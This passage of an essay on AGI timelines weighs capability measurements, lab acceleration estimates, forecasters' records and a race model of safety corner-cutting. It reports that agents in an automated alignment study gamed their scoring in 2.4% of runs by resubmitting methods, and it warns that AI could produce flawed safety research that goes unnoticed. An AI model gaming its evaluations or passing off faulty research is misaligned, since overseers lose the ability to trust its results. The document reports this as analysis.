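The first two are easy to recommend. Chip controls and a long pause are much harder, because each could be very valuable on one timeline and harmful on the other, so a government has to judge how soon AGI will arrive.

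A government that waits for clear evidence before opening arms-control talks could easily be too late, because such talks can take years and Patel's view changed within about three months. It could instead pass a law now that restricts closed-loop self-improvement but takes effect only when a lab gets close to it. That law would do little harm if Erdil is right about 2040, provided that somebody outside the labs can tell when a lab is getting close.

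## Is AGI near? What measured capabilities show

Many people who expect AGI soon extrapolate from trends in the length of tasks AI can finish, its scores across many tests, or how often a customer would accept its work, and estimate when AI will reach human level. Since the summer of 2026 they have also had figures on how much AI speeds up AI research inside the leading labs. The case for a near date depends most on those figures, because a large enough speedup would make AI reach human level sooner on all the other measures.

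### How long a task AI can finish

METR grades a task by how long it takes a skilled person. To build its chart of "time horizons", it paid software engineers and other specialists to do the tasks, then averaged the times of those who succeeded. It gave each AI agent six attempts at every task and fitted a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

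P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human time and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 10 hours and β equal to 1, an agent would have a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 9% chance of completing a 100-hour task. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

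The length of tasks the best AI model could finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The faster doubling raised annual growth from roughly threefold to tenfold.

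Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long. The horizon would have to double log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 times to reach that length, which would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

| Assumptions | Horizon reaches a work month (160 hours) | Horizon reaches a work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
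| 40 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 40 hours now, doubling every 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| 17 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | August 2027 | September 2028 |

The last row allows for an error in the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could mean the true horizons are 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the true horizons are 2.3 times shorter, the work-year horizon arrives four months later, whereas a return to the old doubling time delays it by nineteen months.

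Very long tasks are hard to measure. In January 2026 METR had recorded human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks. It added much longer tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

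The bigger weakness is that METR's tasks are mostly tidy problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers a computer can check. The people METR timed also started each task with as little context as a new hire, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they succeed much less often when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A time horizon of one work year in 2028 would therefore be remarkable without being enough by itself to count as AGI.

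### Combined scores and paid work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models even after older tests become too easy. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had scored Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model released a year earlier, at 154. If the scale hasn't shifted since then, the 20-point gap means recent progress has been faster than the trend.

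*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so nobody can say whether going from 160 to 174 on the index is a bigger improvement than going from 146 to 160. The index can rank models, but a straight line on it doesn't show that ability is growing steadily.

A high score also doesn't show that a model could do an employee's job. Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

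*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests something closer to ordinary work. It gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often the results were at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier.

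That is strong evidence that AI is getting better at more than exams. But a freelance project comes with a brief and ends on delivery, so the freelancer doesn't have to decide whether it is worth doing or deal with the result for years afterwards. The AI also fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and a freelancer with that record would soon run out of clients.

### Hard problems with checkable answers

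On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

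A day earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain algorithms can be. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

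Finding these proofs took invention, but mathematicians had stated each problem precisely long before. A model could try thousands of approaches and needed only one to work, because a checker can reject the failures with little computation. The published proofs also don't show how many problems the models failed to solve.

AI researchers can also test many of their ideas quickly on a small model. But each test uses computing power, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

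### Can AI do the research?

Anthropic ran the most thorough test of this on safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, then posted its score and code for the others to build on.

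Chen and colleagues made cheating difficult. They scored each method on several benchmarks and took the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieved 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, but one that achieved 80% and 0% would score zero. They rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at other things and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

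The leading method improved performance on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. Model fees were about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for two days cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher earned for eight hours.

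Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was not quite fair. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, though Chen and colleagues detected and excluded these runs. Most importantly, people had already chosen the faults and the tests. The study shows that once people have decided what counts as a solution, AI can search for one better than experienced researchers can propose one in a day.

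AI is much worse at deciding what is worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Even that 60% could be luck, since random guessing would do as well about 4% of the time, and testing more models makes it likelier that one gets lucky. Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, even though the models had improved a great deal at other tasks.

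METR found the same weakness in November when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This is partly because reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and there is no quick way to tell whether a research direction was a good choice.

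Because of this gap, AI may speed up the building of powerful models more than the work of making them safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI could produce alignment research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving a lab wrongly confident that it has solved a problem. Mistakes in research on making models more capable are easier to catch, because a bad method usually produces a worse score.

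### How much faster the labs are moving

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It based the estimate on work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount.

The public evidence for the estimate is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data put the ratio between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models put it at 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have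 raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The result also depends heavily on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Lewis's objection also applies, because "twice as fast" has no exact meaning on a scale with unequal units.

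If the pace really has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up by far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose each supplied half the growth before. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra's range for this step is two to three times.
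2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times the labour. The range becomes four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra settles on roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. That is close to Cotra's figure, but the model behind that figure is deliberately simple, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The staff may also be measuring speed when they should be measuring value. METR (2026) distinguished the two in a survey of 349 technical workers. For example, a researcher might use AI to build in an hour a data display that would once have taken days, but that nobody would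 have bothered to build without AI.

The amount of code merged is another rough check. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' productivity, if each line was as good and as concise as before. That assumption may well be too generous, because AI can write wordy code. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

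OpenAI's measurements look less dramatic. The "research intern" it announced in September can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

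### Why the labs' own tasks look harder

In November, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's real work, whereas METR's tests gave about a week.

The gap is wider still when agents must be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons, the lengths of the longest tasks that agents finish four times out of five. For the same models, estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam put OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes and found that it grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predicted.

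This is the best evidence so far against reading METR's line as a forecast of what AI can do in a job. But the 12-minute figure probably understates what the agents can do. Some tasks people give AI are impossible, or depend on information that nobody gave it. If 15% of tasks were like that, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and few agents would manage that except on very short tasks. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to this. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies.

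Agents show both patterns that Narayanan distinguished, consistent failure and random failure. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone has to check every result on the mixed tasks, and checking a long piece of research can take nearly as long as doing it. AI can still save a lab a great deal of time, but people have to stay involved, so it has not yet automated the lab's research.

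### Do ideas or chips limit research?

Algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than many people assumed. Kaplan says they account for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one of about 3 × 10²⁴.

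This seems to support a near date, because if better ideas drive progress, AI that comes up with ideas could speed things up without waiting for new data centres. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, since the final training run may be fairly small even if the experiments that showed the lab how to do it used far more computing power.

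Some recent gains may also be hard to repeat. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article. OpenAI had put much more reinforcement learning into o3. Labs could increase reinforcement learning quickly because they had spent so little on it before. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November 2026, so no slowdown is visible yet.

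In Cotra's model, much depends on experiments. Under the assumptions in the first two steps, doubling the overall pace takes nine times the original research labour. Doubling it again would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast as they originally did, which takes 7² = 49 times the original labour, before allowing for the easy ideas running out. These figures quantify Erdil's bottleneck argument. People who expect an explosion can answer that a lab can't hire five times as many good researchers in a year but might well run five times as many agents, if it can spare the chips from its experiments.

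If AI keeps improving over the next year but Anthropic's progress stays at about twice its old rate, shortages of computing power or good judgement are probably holding the company back. If progress reaches four times the old rate while the company's computing power grows no faster than before, it will be much harder to argue that bottlenecks will prevent an intelligence explosion.

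## Is AGI near? What forecasters predict and how they have fared

The heads of AI labs see how their own models are improving before anyone else does. Some of the dates they predicted for AGI have already passed. The table gives well-known predictions from five of them, though they were not all predicting the same thing.

| Lab leader | Made in | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
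| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027 | Not yet, with a year to go |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, probably before Trump's term ends in January 2029 | OpenAI's executives talk of having reached AGI, which the company defines by economically valuable work |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have, within five years | Open until 2030 |
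| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI smarter than any one person in 2025, and smarter than everyone combined by 2029 | Wrong about 2025, open for 2029 |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | AGI in two, five or ten years, with no definition | Two years have passed, and the rest is open |

### Predictions that have come due

Musk's first predicted date is the clearest miss. In October 2025 the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, so AI was not smarter than any one person in a general sense. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists Musk's date as 2029 and calls his predictions consistent, overlooking the date he missed.

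Amodei made a narrower prediction in early 2025, that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026) found in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that this had largely come true at Anthropic, but that AI wrote only about 20 to 40% of the code at most other businesses.

In October 2025, Altman set two targets for OpenAI: an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail. OpenAI announced the intern on time, though OpenAI itself judged whether the intern met the target.

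The company's talk of AGI is harder to accept, since GPT-6 Astra met the professional standard on only about 21% of freelance projects.

Amodei's main prediction, which Anthropic stated as "powerful AI" by early 2027, is nearly due. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, such AI would have to advance AI research without human help at least as fast as people do now, and do virtually all the remote scientific work in most companies and labs. Amodei accepted on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor by itself, so meeting the early-2027 date would now require an enormous advance within months. He had already extended his timeline slightly in January 2026, when he wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years.

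These few cases suggest that lab leaders are better at predicting what AI will do inside their own companies than what it will do elsewhere. Their forecasts of automated AI research therefore deserve more weight than their forecasts of general ability.

### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

Lab leaders rarely show how they reach their dates. The AI Futures Project publishes its calculations, and visitors to its website can change the assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

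1. **Coding.** This stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace all of a lab's programmers.
2. **Research taste.** Taste here means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human at this, so the lab no longer needs human researchers.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI now improves itself until it reaches its limits. On the way it becomes a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the project's nearest equivalent to AGI.

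Forecasters at first derived the date for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. They chose the horizon at which AI could take over all the coding, then counted the doublings needed to reach it. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months.

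The shape of the curve matters more. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the December 2025 model predicted the Automated Coder in 2029 if each doubling took less time than the last, but in 2034 if every doubling took the same time.

By August 2026 the project preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the gain is *U* − 1. If this gain doubles every *d* months,

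months to Automated Coder = *d* × log₂[(*U* at Automated Coder − 1) / (*U* now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These estimates imply an Automated Coder in 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028.

The later stages depend on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. The project runs many simulations with different assumptions about this. In December 2025, better taste alone was enough to accelerate progress in 38% of them. The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. Lifland moved his date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes.

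### Later, then earlier

The medians of the two best-known forecasters have moved a lot since *AI 2027* came out:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: Superhuman AI Researcher; Lifland: Automated Coder | about the end of 2028 | January 2030 |
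| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

(Kokotajlo's median had already slipped by a year before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.)

The shift to a later forecast in December 2025 had little to do with disappointing AI progress. With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted full automation of coding in December 2031, five years later than the old one. Only about a year of that difference came from new estimates of trends and other settings. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added another year, as did accounting for the computing power that experiments need.

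The other two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had a bug, and it did not account for how improvements tend to become harder to find.

The lower estimate was reasonable but turned out to be too low. Less than three months before METR's November report on Anthropic, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold speedup that the report implied.

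Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by bringing their dates forward sharply. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's August figure for TED-AI was 23%.

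Several methods gave them similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending workers' own estimates of their speedup gives mid-2028. When they reran the old model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027.

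This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on information from Anthropic. The model behind the last method may also be wrong in some basic way if over 96% of its simulations fail to match the present, in which case the few that do match would share the fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

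### What "AI 2027" got right and wrong

Most AGI forecasts give outsiders nothing to check until the predicted date arrives. *AI 2027* also described what would happen along the way, often with numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, after getting more data.

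Some of the numbers were close. The scenario projected yearly revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The scenario also correctly predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and that more specialised agents would begin to change programming.

AI 2027 overestimated progress on benchmarks. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that China would be pooling its AI companies' research by mid-2026, and there was no sign of that in August.

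In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. At the graded pace, 65% of the scenario's, the same events would come 2.7 to 4.2 years after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

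They graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average them. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by type, gives a median pace of 84%. A chart in the original scenario also contained an error. Measured time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as on the corrected curve, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published one.

*AI 2027* overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research in 2025 but underestimated it for 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup in November was five months ahead of the scenario. Its predictions about superintelligence remain untested.

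### Surveys and forecasting sites

People who don't forecast AGI for a living usually give later dates:

| Source | Who answered | What would count | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | AI researchers: 2,778 in all, 1,714 on this question | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A standing panel of experts | A commercial system beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
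| Metaculus, June 2025 | Users of a public forecasting site | One system passes a long Turing test and several other tests, including assembling a model car | 2033 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, December 2025 | Users of two forecasting sites | A mixture of AGI questions | 2030 |

The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, as an example of how suddenly opinion can move. In 2016 researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2061, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and in 2022 the date was still 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On Metaculus, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

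The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has already been too cautious about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In 2025, a quarter of its experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. AI solved one around October 2026.

The panel may have been too cautious about programming as well. In spring 2026, its median forecast was that AI would complete eight-hour programming tasks four times out of five by 2030. By autumn, Naam's comparison implied that OpenAI's models could handle benchmark tasks of about six and a half hours, though only much shorter tasks from the company's own work.

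Both examples suggest that the panel's forecasts can lag behind events. They don't show that its date for AGI is wrong, since AGI requires much more than solving problems that are easy to check.

### Why the dates differ so much

Some of the gap comes from how the question is worded. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who gave probabilities for set years ("fixed-years" questions) implied much later dates than those who named years for set probabilities ("fixed-probabilities" questions).

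Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance within ten years and 30% within twenty, because anything higher feels reckless. A smooth curve through those answers might not reach 50% for almost forty years. But if asked directly for the year by which AGI is 50% likely, the same person might say 2045. People evidently don't have a whole probability distribution in mind, so the way a survey asks its questions partly shapes the opinions they report.

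The groups also contain different kinds of people. A survey may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. The AI Futures Project suspects that most experts haven't thought much about AGI. That may be true, but people who think about it full time often do so because they already expect it soon, which is also a selection effect.

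Forecasters also predict the dates of different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes the year someone builds a capable AI, the year it changes the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change course. Amodei expects human-level AI to spread slowly, so he predicted that it would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs over one to five years. Someone who takes "AGI in two years" to mean that office jobs will be gone by then will reject the forecast because they misread it.

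### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that AI couldn't learn on the job as people do and was therefore much less useful than its test scores suggested. In November he began to expect superintelligence by 2030, though he kept much of his earlier view.

Patel first cited evidence from inside the labs. Over the summer, coding agent use by the top tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading over 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures show that the labs trust agents with far more work, but they don't measure how much better the resulting research was.

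Mathematics impressed him most. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proofs but showed little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without that ability.

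He then argued that AI research needs the ability even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a new theory can matter more than a hundred proofs, whereas an AI lab mostly wants a method that makes its models better, even if nobody can explain it. Much of AI research involves combining known ideas and trying many of them, which AI is already good at. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredients were already known.

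This is a good argument about which skills AI research needs, but it's weaker on computing power, because testing a training method takes far more of it than checking a proof. The transformer also looks easier to invent now that everyone knows which ideas mattered. In 2015 a researcher would have had to pick them out from many others that looked promising.

One reader replied that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely accepted the point. He still thinks it naive to expect present models to take over all office work, but he claims that they could automate AI research first and that this research would then supply the abilities they lack.

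### Are the labs' forecasts sales talk?

AI companies need enormous investment, which gives them a reason to say that AGI is near. The most useful prediction for raising money would be a date close enough to excite investors but too far away for anyone to check before investing. Kahn describes Amodei's January essay as partly a very long marketing message, though he doesn't think Amodei is insincere.

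Amodei's forecast for AGI has slipped by at most a year in sixteen months, from 2026 or 2027 to "within two years" in January 2026 and then to 2028 in Anthropic's May paper. So he hasn't simply promised AGI "in two years" each time he was asked, as we would expect if the forecasts were only sales talk.

Employees who leave no longer have a product to sell, yet the best-known ones don't give later dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to give up company shares that made up most of his family's wealth to keep the right to criticise it. He now expects fully automated AI research in 2027, before Altman's target of March 2028. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, a more alarming forecast than a company would normally use to sell a product.

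Neither man is fully neutral. Christiano has joined OpenAI's board, though Patel notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, and Kokotajlo's organisation gets attention because its forecasts are dramatic. People who choose to work at AI labs are also more likely than most people to think AGI is near, and may still think so after they leave.

That kind of selection explains the labs' optimism better than dishonesty does. In about 2001, Shane Legg was already predicting human-level AI by 2028. He had nothing to sell then, since he didn't co-found DeepMind until roughly nine years later. But someone who expected AGI in 2100 would have been much less likely to found the company. Lab founders will therefore tend to give early dates regardless of when AGI will arrive, and their agreement isn't strong evidence even if they are sincere. A senior post at an AI company doesn't force anyone to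 predict AGI soon, though, as Yann LeCun's date was 2040 to 2050 or later when he worked at Meta.

Anthropic's share prospectus gives another reason to doubt the charge. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, and Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra, using METR's report, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold, so the company's statement was more cautious than an outsider's. Anthropic may have been cautious because crossing a safety threshold can bring extra duties.

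During 2025, outsiders' AGI dates often moved away from the labs'. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps with time horizons of eight hours by August. Horizons were doubling in about 135 days instead of the historical 210, but there was no large jump. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved to later dates.

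In 2026 forecasters moved closer to the labs' predictions. In January Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March Cotra thought those forecasts were much too conservative, and GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours in the autumn. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research and moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. Even Erdil's predicted date is much earlier than it was in 2025.

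Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues against dismissing people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, because they include pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records. That seems right, although many of those who revised their dates in November know one another and were reacting to the same heavily redacted report. The next survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should be a better test of outside opinion, because the panel includes people who earned their forecasting records on questions unrelated to AI.

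## Does a close race make labs less careful?

Some of the best-known forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. A lab that agrees might test its models more carefully because the danger is close, or it might skip tests because its rivals are also nearing that point.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to work out when a race makes its winner reckless. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of how careful the losers were.

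Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

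- It can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ.
- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader would rather win with fewer precautions than lose to a rival that takes fewer still, so it cuts its own until the follower no longer gains by overtaking:

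leader's safety = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1

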